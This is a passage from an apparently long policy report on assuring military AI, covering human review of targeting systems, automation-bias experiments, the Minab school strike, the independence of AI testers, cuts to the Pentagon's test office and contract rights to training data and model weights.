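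| Supervises and can stop | A weapon fires after 20 seconds unless an officer objects | The weapon fires |
| Handles exceptions | A system acts by itself and refers only doubtful cases | The system acts, except in the cases it referred |

A supervisor can be present without having any real control. Suppose a system proposes six targets a minute and attacks each one unless an officer stops it. If the officer needs 15 seconds to examine a target, they can examine only four a minute, and the weapon will attack the other two before anyone has looked at them. An inquiry could still truthfully record that a human was supervising and had a working stop button.

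The first arrangement can also give the software more influence than it seems to. If the detector marks 509 of 10,000 pictures and the analyst opens only those, the analyst is in effect relying on the software alone to rule out the other 9,491. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends that when AI gives an operator "advice", the team should identify what other sources the operator has and where they come from. Without another source, such as radio intercepts, that could give a reason to disagree, the analyst can only accept the detector's advice or guess.

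Some systems can switch between modes of human oversight. An air-defence system might normally require human approval but switch to human supervision when many missiles arrive at once. The Ministry requires teams to assess how each mode affects people and how it divides work between people and AI. This is sensible because the system will probably be in the riskier mode when its operators are busiest.

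### How many errors reviewers remove

Suppose a system produces 1,000 alerts a day and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 20 remain, or 2% of all alerts. If they catch only 20% because they trust the system or are rushed, 40 remain, or 4%. In either case, the unit could tell an approver that a human checks every output.

This calculation assumes that reviewers never reject a correct alert. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn:

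remaining error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If 5% of 1,000 alerts are wrong (*e*) and reviewers catch 60% of those errors (*c*), 20 of the 50 errors remain. If the reviewers also wrongly overturn 3% of the correct alerts (*f*), they add about 28 errors, which brings the total to 48, almost as many as before the review. At a 20% catch rate, review increases the total once *f* exceeds about 1%. The two kinds of error may not matter equally, though. Wrongly rejecting a proposed target lets an enemy truck escape, but wrongly accepting one may kill civilians, so review could be worth having even if it increased the total number of errors.

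Review also takes time. Checking 1,000 alerts a day at five minutes each takes more than 83 hours, or over eight hours of unbroken work for each of ten people. Suppose the unit has only four analysts, each working eight hours. They can spend just under two minutes on every alert, or five minutes on each of 384 alerts and leave the rest unchecked. Assume that the catch rate is 20% when they hurry and 60% when they take five minutes.

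| What the four analysts do | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 1,000 in a hurry | 10 | 40 |
| Check 384 chosen at random, properly | About 12 | About 38 |
| Check the 384 least confident outputs, which contain 40 of the errors, properly | 24 | 26 |

Properly checking a random 384 of the 1,000 outputs works about as well as rushing through all of them. It is also more honest, because the unit can label the other 616 as unchecked instead of giving them a worthless approval. Choosing the lowest-confidence outputs instead of a random sample works much better here, which is the argument for having people review only exceptions.

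That case depends on the system being less confident when it is wrong. In the US Air Force test, the program stayed confident while it was usually wrong, so a low-confidence rule might have sent very few of the errors for review. If the 384 least confident alerts contained only ten of the 50 errors, the analysts would catch six and miss 44, which is worse than if they had reviewed 384 alerts at random. A unit that reviews by exception should also check a random sample of confident outputs.

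Improving the software can make reviewers less likely to catch its errors. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, and a good system makes few errors. Suppose an update cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%, and reviewers, who now seldom find anything wrong, catch 20% of errors instead of 60%. The rate of uncaught errors falls only from 2% to 1.6%, so the unit acts on 20% fewer errors even though the software makes 60% fewer.

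A unit can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting errors among the real outputs, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into baggage scans. About 92 planted errors are enough to estimate a 60% catch rate to within ten percentage points. At five a day, that takes less than three weeks. The planted errors also give reviewers something to find, which may keep them alert. Somebody has to remove the ones that reviewers miss, or a false target could reach a commander.

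### The evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. In March 2003 the operators of an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that their system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. The aircraft was returning from a mission over Iraq, and both crew members died.

The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output that is better than their own judgement. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as an example of a crew rejecting correct information from its own combat system. The US Navy's inquiry found that the system had recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

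*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest relevant experiment. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, the UK, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Each person had to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had either seven or ten seconds to look.

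In most rounds, the respondent gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right. People changed their answers most readily when they believed the adviser was well tested. Beginners with some knowledge of AI were more at risk of automation bias than people who knew it well. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

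In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the right answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0% of the time. Cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the comparison group in 45.1%.

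Those percentages are shares of all rounds in the comparison, including those in which the advice was right. The rate at which people follow wrong advice is more useful to a reviewer. In the study's statistical model, this rate is 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background and beliefs about AI.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are less reliable. The researchers say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. But the cadets' total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number expected from counting every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% is about 519), and the same is true of the public's total. If the researchers did count every such round, many of the apparent rejections came from people who already agreed with the correct advice and so had no reason to change their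 answer. The 44% is therefore weak evidence that cadets distrust AI.

The finding that cadets showed less automation bias is more convincing, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. Cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public, when guessing would give 50%. The public were close to guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice. The difference remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the groups differed in other ways too. More cadets studied science or engineering, only 45% of those invited completed the survey, and they took it three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

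The experiment also tests only one kind of automation bias, which is following a wrong recommendation. It doesn't test whether people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. For the truck detector, this second kind is the bigger danger, since an unmarked frame gives the analyst no advice to question. The researchers call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so other evidence is scarce. The participants were students who judged aircraft for ten seconds at a time, and their results may not apply well to intelligence analysts at the end of a night shift.

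### Designs and training that help

Telling reviewers how well a system has performed in tests can change their behaviour. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The matched group of the public barely reacted to either description. The cadets' response would be sensible in a real headquarters, but in the experiment the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Reviewers who pay attention to test results will therefore be misled if a supplier exaggerates them.

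Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A detector that gives an analyst a confidently worded reason for marking a truck could therefore do more harm than one that shows the unaltered picture and the time of the last radio intercept.

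Another option is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. The aircraft experiment worked this way, so it may understate how often people follow wrong advice when they see the machine's answer first. For the truck detector, reviewers would have to examine all 10,000 daily pictures themselves, which the detector is meant to avoid. The option would be practical for the strike system that proposes 100 vehicles a month, where ten minutes per vehicle would add less than 17 hours of work a month.

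The UK Ministry of Defence says it is essential for training to include edge cases that stress the team of people and AI and force it to fall back on other ways of working. An exercise might feed the truck detector pictures from a dirty camera, see how long the analysts take to notice, then make them finish the search without the detector. The Ministry also wants training to help users match their trust to how well the system works in different conditions. If the pattern in the nine-country experiment holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could be worse than none, because it might give people confidence in AI before they know how it fails.

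### The Digital Targeting Web

The Digital Targeting Web is the Ministry's plan to link sensors, "deciders" and weapons across all the armed forces. The government has announced £1 billion for it and promised a minimum version in 2026 and the Web itself in 2027. A briefing from POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes the Web as a decision support system for human operators. The Ministry's public account is therefore closest to the first two arrangements in the table.

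The briefing gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a ship detects drones heading for a British base, and people at a headquarters confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot them down. In the other, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms its position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby. The briefing does not specify who gives the order to fire in the second example.

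Richard Barrons, a retired general who helped write the Strategic Defence Review, described the Web to MPs in July 2026. Drone Wars UK quotes him as saying that AI would manage the data, "supervised by clever people", and that the Web would support decisions such as ranking targets and allocating them to weapons. A ranking is hard to supervise because an officer can check whether the first target on a list is a tank, but can't easily tell that the software should have ranked the fortieth target first.

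Much less is in use than these descriptions might suggest. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published by the defence think tank RUSI in November 2026, found strong foundations but gaps in putting the plan into practice. The most advanced publicly known work is the Army's Project Asgard, a digital system for finding and attacking targets at longer range, which will contribute to the Web. The Army took a prototype to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. In January 2026 the Ministry named 26 companies that will develop "advanced digital decision-supporting capabilities" for Asgard over four years, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The magazine called them autonomous targeting systems. According to Parliament's briefing, the UK does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons that act without human involvement.

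Having a person approve each target may be practical, although speed is the main argument for involving people only in exceptions. Ukraine's Delta system, which does a similar job to the planned Web, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, according to Ukraine's digital ministry. At five minutes per target, approving 2,000 targets would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. An army could find that many officers, or twice as many to allow for rejected proposals. Approval becomes impossible when each decision has to take seconds, as with incoming missiles, but most tanks and supply trucks allow more time.

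### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American Tomahawk missile strike on a primary school in Minab killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval medical facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The school's grounds had once been part of the military site, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years, and satellite pictures showed brightly painted walls and sports facilities.

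Drone Wars UK summarises a Bloomberg investigation based partly on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The officials said that staff had reassessed and approved more than 1,000 potential targets in a few days, work that took weeks or months in earlier conflicts. According to the account, some staff at US Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven, the American targeting system, and some expected it to flag out-of-date information. If that account is right, they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, a kind of error that the West Point experiment left out.

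Palantir, which makes the Maven software, says that it does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Staff can still rely on a program for a check that its maker never promised. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the information in Maven, but that users often come to understand such tools differently.

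Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag problems human reviewers may have missed. These could well have caught an old record like the one for the school. They could also make reviewers less careful about problems the software still doesn't check for.

The Pentagon announced an investigation in March 2026 but had not published a report more than six months later, according to Drone Wars UK. Without the findings, outsiders can't tell whether a person or the software first proposed the school as a target, how recent a picture the reviewers had, or how long they spent on the review.

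## Who does the testing and how independent they are

The truck detector's error rate and its reviewers' catch rate are both estimates from tests. The supplier, the unit that will use the detector, or a government laboratory could run those tests. The Ministry could also pay for third-party assurance, which is testing or review by a company that neither built the detector nor will use it. These testers would probably report different faults, because their access, skills and incentives differ.

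### Four testers of one detector

| Tester | Access | Skill | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | The whole model and its training data, but perhaps few secret pictures | Knows the model best, and may know little about war | Wants the sale |
| The unit's own staff | Real missions and the analysts who will use the marks | Know the job, but seldom know machine learning | Want a tool that works, but may be under pressure to adopt one quickly |
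| A government laboratory or test office | Secret data, and sometimes a legal right to see results | Long experience of testing weapons, but often too few AI specialists | Has nothing to sell, but may answer to the same ministers as the project |
| An outside company | Whatever its contract allows | Often specialises in testing AI | Wants more work from whoever is paying |

The supplier can inspect the model's internals, retrain it and run it on a million pictures overnight. But the supplier is likely to miss failures in situations it did not anticipate. If its engineers never thought of camouflage netting, neither the training pictures nor the test pictures will include it.

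A supplier also has the strongest reason to pass a bad product, so its pass is weaker evidence that the product is good. Suppose 70% of the detectors on the market meet the unit's targets, and any tester passes 95% of those. If a tester with no stake in the result also passes 10% of the bad ones, 96% of the detectors it passes are good. If suppliers pass 60% of their own bad detectors, by choosing easy pictures or repeating the test until it goes well, only 79% of the detectors they pass are good, which is not much better than the 70% expected from picking at random. A supplier's admission of a fault is easier to believe, since suppliers have no reason to invent one.

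The unit's analysts notice things that a laboratory might not, such as marks too faint to see on the screens they use. They are bad at finding rare faults, because a few weeks of trials may include few trucks. They are worse at finding flaws that an enemy planted, because ordinary use may never trigger them. They also get used to a tool's faults. For example, analysts who have learned to ignore its marks in woodland may not think to report the problem.

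Dstl can use secret material and has no product to sell. It stayed in government in 2001, when ministers split up the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency and turned the larger part into a company, QinetiQ. But if Dstl tests a detector for a week on its own computers, it may not learn how the detector behaves on the unit's hardware or when tired analysts use it. Dstl also commissions research, so it may sometimes have to test a product that grew out of its own ideas.

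An outside company that tests AI for many clients will have seen faults that are new to the Ministry. The faults it misses depend largely on its contract. Without the training data it may not find a planted flaw, and without security clearance it can't test a vehicle detector on secret pictures of the enemy's newest vehicle. It may also be slow to report bad results to a client that could hire it again.

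The loss of an RAF Nimrod in 2006 shows that an outside check can fail. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review, published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. BAE Systems had prepared the safety case and left about 40% of the hazards open. The Ministry's project team accepted it, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported it without checking it properly.

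### What a second tester adds

Two testers who work separately can estimate how many faults neither has found. Suppose the supplier lists 20 conditions in which the detector fails, an outside company lists 15, and ten appear on both lists. The outside company has found half of the supplier's faults. If it has also found about half of all the faults, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

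The method depends on the testers being independent. If the outside company uses the supplier's pictures and list of attacks, 14 of the 15 faults it finds might be among the supplier's 20. The calculation then gives a total of 20 × 15 / 14, or about 21. The two have found 21 between them, so the detector appears to have no faults left to find. Even testers who never speak to each other tend to find the same easy faults, so the estimate is usually too low.

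A company with no financial tie to the supplier adds little if it reruns the supplier's tests, so a buyer should ask where a tester got its test images and methods as well as who pays it.

### The market for outside testing

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily British organisations can buy AI assurance services. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, produced the study with support from Imperial College London. Between August and October 2025, the researchers reviewed government guidance and public information about the market, and held 15 interviews with officials and companies.

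Researchers found that the intelligence agencies do most of their own assurance. They adopted AI early, when there was hardly anyone to hire for this work, and they had the skills to do it themselves. They now buy outside tools mainly for specialised tasks. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has released one of its own tools, Bailo, which stores models with their model cards and puts each card through a technical review and a policy review.

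Defence is larger and more fragmented. It has long experience of testing dangerous equipment, but interviewees called its AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". Several said it was "critical" to have outside testers, because the Ministry lacks the people and resources to do everything itself. One said that colleagues saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and valued it less than "running toward delivery". This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the Ministry is not uniformly cautious.

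Many police forces are at an early stage. The researchers describe them as relatively risk-averse, whereas defence's willingness to take risks depends partly on the need for an advantage in wartime. The police hired the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. Police forces often can't describe sensitive work to the whole market, so they return to the same few vetted firms and worry about becoming dependent on them.

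Organisations with plenty of expertise tend to test their own AI, while those with little hire outside testers. The buyers who most need outside testers therefore have the most trouble judging how good they are. No certificate exists to help them, and interviewees used "assurance" to mean anything from narrow technical tests to compliance paperwork. Some buyers assume that anything the government has bought must already have been through assurance.

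Other obstacles also keep demand low. Secrecy limits the choice to companies with security-cleared staff, and some officials distrust a process that happens entirely "outside of Crown control". Much of the funding for autonomy in defence was also not due until 2027.

Testing companies often can't see the training data or learn how the customer will use the system. Official guidance is too general for them to know what standard to test against. Contracts are short, and a small firm may not survive if a pilot doesn't lead to further work. Testing companies are waiting for clear demand from buyers, who are waiting for testers they can trust. Many firms also concentrate on the most advanced models, while their customers need to check much simpler ones, which would include the truck detector.

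Fifteen anonymous interviews can't show how common these problems are. The claim that national security organisations generally do assurance well came from one interviewee. Companies that sell assurance also have an interest in a bigger market. But the finding about skills agrees with the Ministry's first round of annual statements, in which every organisation reported a shortage of qualified people.

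### Who won the Defence AI Centre's support contracts

The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) has since hired outside help for its own programmes. In July 2025, the Ministry of Defence's *Pipeline Notice DDAI 006 DAIC AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025) announced a competition covering the Centre's four programmes and a data science service across them. The Ministry's award notice of 16 December, *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025), lists the winners.

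| Lot | The work it supports | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| AI Data & Technology | The technical foundations for running AI, from office systems to the battlefield | Capgemini |
| AI Assurance | Common processes, tools and risk frameworks for assurance across defence | Deloitte |
| Generative AI | Safe and effective use of language models | Applied Data Science Partners |
| Battlespace Advantage | AI in planning, mission and combat systems | Rowden Technologies |
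| Data Science | Prototypes, their evaluation, and expert advice across the programmes | Advai |

Deloitte, a general consultancy, won the assurance work, while Advai, a testing specialist, won the data science work. The notices don't show which firms bid for which lots, so Advai may not have bid for the assurance contract.

The total value is £17.5 million before tax. In the July notice, the Ministry planned to treat this as a ceiling and order work in stages over two years, with an option for a third. It did not publish the value of each lot, so outsiders cannot tell how much it might spend on assurance.

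The Ministry received 49 tenders. It had planned to let each supplier bid for at most two lots, so if each tender was for one lot, there were at least 25 bidders. That suggests healthy competition for technical support in general, but it is weaker evidence about the supply of AI testers, because only one of the five lots was mainly about assurance.

The award notice lists price as the only award criterion, but that entry may be unreliable, because the same form gives the number of an earlier notice as "2010/S 123-123456", which looks like a leftover placeholder. The Ministry had said it would set out the evaluation criteria in the tender documents. If price was the only criterion, that would be worrying, because the cheapest testers may charge less because they test less.

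### One firm in several roles

According to the July notice, the winner of the data science lot would build AI tools for users up to an early prototype. It would also develop the measures and assurance processes for evaluating prototypes, and give expert advice on AI from other suppliers. Advai, which helped develop the AI Model Arena, won that lot.

One company could therefore build a truck detector, help design the test for competing detectors, and advise the Ministry on whether a competitor's detector works well. The notices describe what the Ministry may order, and no public evidence shows that Advai has done all of this for the same task or treated anyone unfairly. The overlap also has advantages, because few firms have the skills and people who build prototypes learn how such systems fail.

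Tests could be biased without anyone being dishonest. If Advai's engineers built a prototype and their colleagues then chose the test pictures, they would naturally include the conditions the company had thought about and built its prototype to handle. A competing detector might score slightly lower because its makers had focused on different conditions. Suppliers might also hesitate to submit their best models if they thought the firm running the platform could learn from them.

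Deloitte could face a milder version of the same problem. It will support the programme that sets assurance processes for all of defence and, given its size, may also advise companies that have to satisfy those processes.

Some safeguards are visible. The Arena's automatic scoring leaves little room for favouritism, although someone still has to choose the pictures. Firms could bid for no more than two lots, so none could win them all. But the Ministry introduced this limit to attract a wider range of specialised suppliers, and one firm could still have won both assurance and data science.

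Neither notice contains a rule on conflicts of interest, but the contracts may well contain one, since the Ministry put the detailed terms in the tender documents. The competition ran under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which require public buyers to prevent, identify and remedy conflicts in their procurements. The Procurement Act 2023, which covers newer competitions, requires buyers to prepare a conflicts assessment and keep it up to date. These duties mainly protect the fairness of a purchase, so they may not cover technical advice that a firm gives when no purchase is under way.

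American federal procurement rules have long dealt with this problem more directly. Under them, a contractor should not evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, without safeguards to keep the evaluation objective. The Ministry could publish a similar rule for the Arena. A firm that helped design a test would not enter a model in it or advise anyone who did, and Dstl or another body would choose the final pictures. This would cost little and would protect Advai's competitors, and Advai itself from suspicion.

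### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The United States has tried to secure independent testing by law. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), after scandals over weapons that performed badly. The armed services run most of the tests, and the office checks their plans and reports on the results to the defence secretary and Congress. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, the law requires the director to be appointed "without regard to political affiliation".

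These protections did not stop Pete Hegseth from shrinking the office. On 27 May 2025 he ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gave a lower starting figure of 94 staff, including military personnel. Because these starting figures differ, some accounts describe a cut of about half and others about three quarters.

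Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cited unnamed sources who said that the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project, had at least partly triggered the decision.

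Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that former senior defence officials accepted that cuts to US defence testing might get weapons into service faster, but feared the loss of independent oversight. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging".

The best evidence of the effects is GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress. The number of authorised civilian posts fell to 30 in June 2025 and had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare team had shrunk from 19 posts to five, while the cyber team had recovered to nine of its original ten. The office had also abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*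 (2026).

The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The load still rose from about two programmes per authorised civilian post to nearly four.

Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and that gaps had opened in subjects such as electronic warfare. They had fewer secure rooms for classified work, and they lost access to test data for about two months because Hegseth ended the support contract with the non-profit institute that managed it. Some feared that the services would use a faster purchasing route to avoid operational tests. Of roughly 110 projects on that route, only 15 were on the office's list in February 2026.

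GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight, though the changes had also streamlined some processes. Much of its evidence about risk comes from staff, who have an interest in a larger office. As Military Times noted, the audit did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed. Such a fault might take years to appear, and with less testing, fewer people would be looking for it. The office's acting head was more positive, writing in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it had continued to provide "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations".

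Congress responded to the cuts by passing a law that requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. It also told the office to report on the effects of the cuts, and that report was overdue by May 2026. Amy Henninger became director in March 2026, and in June the office was still analysing its staffing and workload.

By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed its past annual reports from its public website. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to piece together the weaknesses of American forces, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable for new reports, since AI is good at combining scattered details, but it is a weaker reason to withdraw old ones that anybody could already have copied. POGO, an open-government watchdog, found on 17 August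 that the files were still online but without links to them, and posted its own copies.

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), members of Congress asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They argued that the law requires an unclassified version for Congress. They also asked how the office would measure its performance, including in any duties it handed to automation and AI.

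The case shows that a legal guarantee of independence achieves little without staff, data and a place to work. It also affects Britain, which buys a lot of American equipment. British buyers may still see secret test results, but an American programme without independent oversight will have fewer to share.

### How far an ally can rely on another's tests

Under a long-standing agreement, a NATO member can ask the country where a supplier is based to check the supplier's quality controls on its behalf. This works well for checking whether a factory follows its own procedures, but it is less useful for finding out whether a detector will find trucks in a particular forest.

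In February 2023 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which it planned to finish by the end of that year. The standard was meant to help companies and institutions show that their projects complied with international law and NATO's values. NATO does not seem to have announced any certified military systems since. Such a certificate could save an ally from repeating checks of a supplier's records and legal reviews, but the ally would still need evidence about the system's performance.

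The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, so it does not fill the gap. In May 2025 the European Defence Agency published a white paper that called for "product-neutral evaluations" of military AI, based on standards relevant to military systems. It also proposed a shared European record of AI risks, a plan for defence standards and common requirements for test facilities. The paper is not binding and describes its approach as "food for thought".

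Ten of the white paper's 16 authors worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. The paper therefore draws on practical knowledge, but these companies would have to pass any tests based on it. Two of the testing products in its European Defence Agency annex come from Ansys and IABG, whose employees helped write the paper. The annex presents them as examples and doesn't recommend them over other products, but a product-neutral standard would need authors with less at stake.

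The annex also shows that reviews become independent only gradually over its ten steps. The head of the research team typically leads the first review, and the military may take part. At the next step, the panel consists only of the research team and the customer's technical experts. This makes sense for early research, when the aim is to improve an idea, but an ally should give these reviews less weight than later tests by people outside the project.

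Without a common standard, one ally has to examine another's test results directly. The truck detector errs far more often in woodland than on open ground. If an allied army tested it mostly on open ground and reported a single error rate, that rate would understate the errors a British unit could expect in woodland. If the ally gives separate figures for each kind of terrain, the unit can calculate the rate for its own mix of terrain.

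The ally's separate figures help only if the British unit uses the same version of the software, the same type of camera and similar flying heights. If any of these differs, the unit needs its own tests, though it can run far fewer if its results agree with the ally's. Ideally, the ally should also share the pictures, so that British testers can repeat the test on some of them and check the labels.

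An ally may share only a summary of its test results for a detector, to keep the detector's weaknesses from an enemy. An ally that hopes to export the detector also has some of the same incentives as a supplier. A summary with a pass mark would give Responsible AI Senior Officers little evidence to use when they check foreign AI against British policy.

### Certifying testers and buying their work separately

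In her CSIS brief, Cooke proposes three measures to give the Ministry a better supply of outside testers. First, the DAIC would publish the minimum assurance it expects at each of the five risk ratings in JSP 936, so that testers know what to test against and suppliers know what evidence to prepare. Karner and colleagues found problems with both. The thresholds would need to be specific enough for a small firm to work out its price, such as "3,000 independent pictures without an error, from at least 300 flights" rather than "adequate testing".

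Cooke also proposes building a defence certificate for testing companies on top of a civilian one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is working towards professional certification for AI assurance and has an £11 million fund to support new methods. A firm with the civilian certificate would already meet the first set of requirements for defence work, and the DAIC would add criteria on operations, law and security. The precedent is Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate that the Ministry already requires for some contracts.

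Certification should make it easier to exclude incompetent testers, but a certificate applies to a company, not to the quality of a particular test. A qualified company can still do poor work, as QinetiQ did when it advised on the Nimrod. The Ministry would also need to recheck some finished tests at random, using pictures the tester had not seen, and withdraw the certificate from firms that had missed obvious faults.

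The third proposal is for the Ministry's commercial staff to set up a separate route for buying assurance as a service, with contracts to test systems, validate models and monitor them in service "independently of the AI system being assured". The DAIC would specify the work and act as the technical buyer. At present a supplier can include testing in its price and choose who does it, which gives the tester a reason to please the supplier.

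Separate contracts would remove that reason, but if project teams chose and paid the tester, they might still stop hiring a firm that kept failing systems. Cooke's choice of the DAIC as technical buyer therefore matters, because the DAIC can judge a tester over many projects and has less at stake in any one of them. It is not entirely neutral, since its job is also to speed up the use of AI. Paying for the test whatever the result, and sending the full report to the approver and the project team at the same time, would further reduce the pressure on the tester.

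The DAIC would also have to decide whether its own advisers could compete for this work. A firm that helped write the thresholds would know them better than its competitors and might have written them to suit its own tools. Excluding Deloitte and Advai would avoid the problem, but in a market with few cleared specialists it could exclude some of the best testers. A rule that barred firms only from tests they had helped design and tests of systems they had helped build might be enough.

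## What contracts must secure

Paying testers separately from suppliers makes them more independent, but they can examine only what the Ministry has a right to show them. If the contract for the truck detector provides only a program that marks pictures, a tester can measure how often the marks are right, but only the supplier can look for tampering in the training pictures or work out why the detector misses trucks under trees. The Ministry has to agree the testers' access before it signs the contract, because a supplier has less reason to grant it once a unit depends on the product.

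### What each check needs

| Asset | For the truck detector | Checks that fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The labelled pictures it learned from | Looking for planted examples, and for test pictures that leaked into training |
| Model weights | The numbers it learned | Attacking it as an enemy with a stolen copy would, and confirming that the unit runs the version that passed |
| Evaluation data | The supplier's test pictures and correct answers | Repeating the supplier's tests and checking its labels |
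| Operating logs | Past pictures, the marks on them and the version running at the time | Scoring old marks when the truth emerges, and investigating accidents |
| Settings | The confidence needed for a mark, the size of the pictures and so on | Reproducing a test result |

Settings are easy to overlook. Suppose a detector found 95% of the trucks in the supplier's test, which counted every detection with at least 50% confidence. An engineer then raises the threshold to 80% to reduce false alarms, and the detector finds only 82%. The weights have not changed, so a team with no record of the settings may spend weeks looking for drift.

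Logs are most at risk when the supplier runs the model on its own computers. If the contract lets the supplier delete logs after 90 days, the unit can't score the detector against a document captured four months later. The supplier could also replace the model without warning, so the contract needs to require notice of new versions.

The assets the Ministry needs depend on the system. Logs and notice of changes may be enough for a chatbot that answers questions about leave, while a system that proposes artillery targets probably justifies asking for everything in the table. The Ministry needs permission to inspect the assets, run tests on them and show them to an outside tester, but it doesn't need to own them. A licence that lets the unit use a model but forbids it to share the model with other companies would rule out much third-party assurance.

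### The directive and the standard conditions

The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to have as much confidence in AI they buy as in AI built for them. Suppliers must show that they have suitable people, processes and experience. Teams must document where all training and test data came from, including data from third parties. A supplier that builds on open-source or commercial software must argue convincingly that this doesn't undermine confidence in the product.

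These rules are compulsory, but the guidance on contract terms is only good practice. Contracting conditions "should consider" support throughout a system's life, including access to data, algorithms and models, and should make clear who owns these and the tests. A team could consider access, decide it costs too much and still comply, but it would then have to document the origin of data it has no right to see.

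The Ministry builds its contracts from standard conditions called DEFCONs. In her CSIS brief, Cooke writes that the conditions for intellectual property and technical data were designed around patents, designs and technical documents. Those conditions suit an armoured vehicle, because another firm can make spare parts from the drawings. With the truck detector, another firm could learn to operate the system from its manual but could not retrain it. The Ministry also has conditions for software, but Cooke finds that none covers training data, weights, evaluation data or configuration files. Project teams can still negotiate their own clauses, so a particular contract may include the necessary rights despite this gap.

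### The Turing Institute's framework

Powell and Oswald's *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Alan Turing Institute, 2024) proposed an assurance framework tailored to AI that British security bodies obtain from outside suppliers. Powell and Oswald knew of no earlier concrete proposal. Between June and September 2023, they reviewed the literature, interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities, and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

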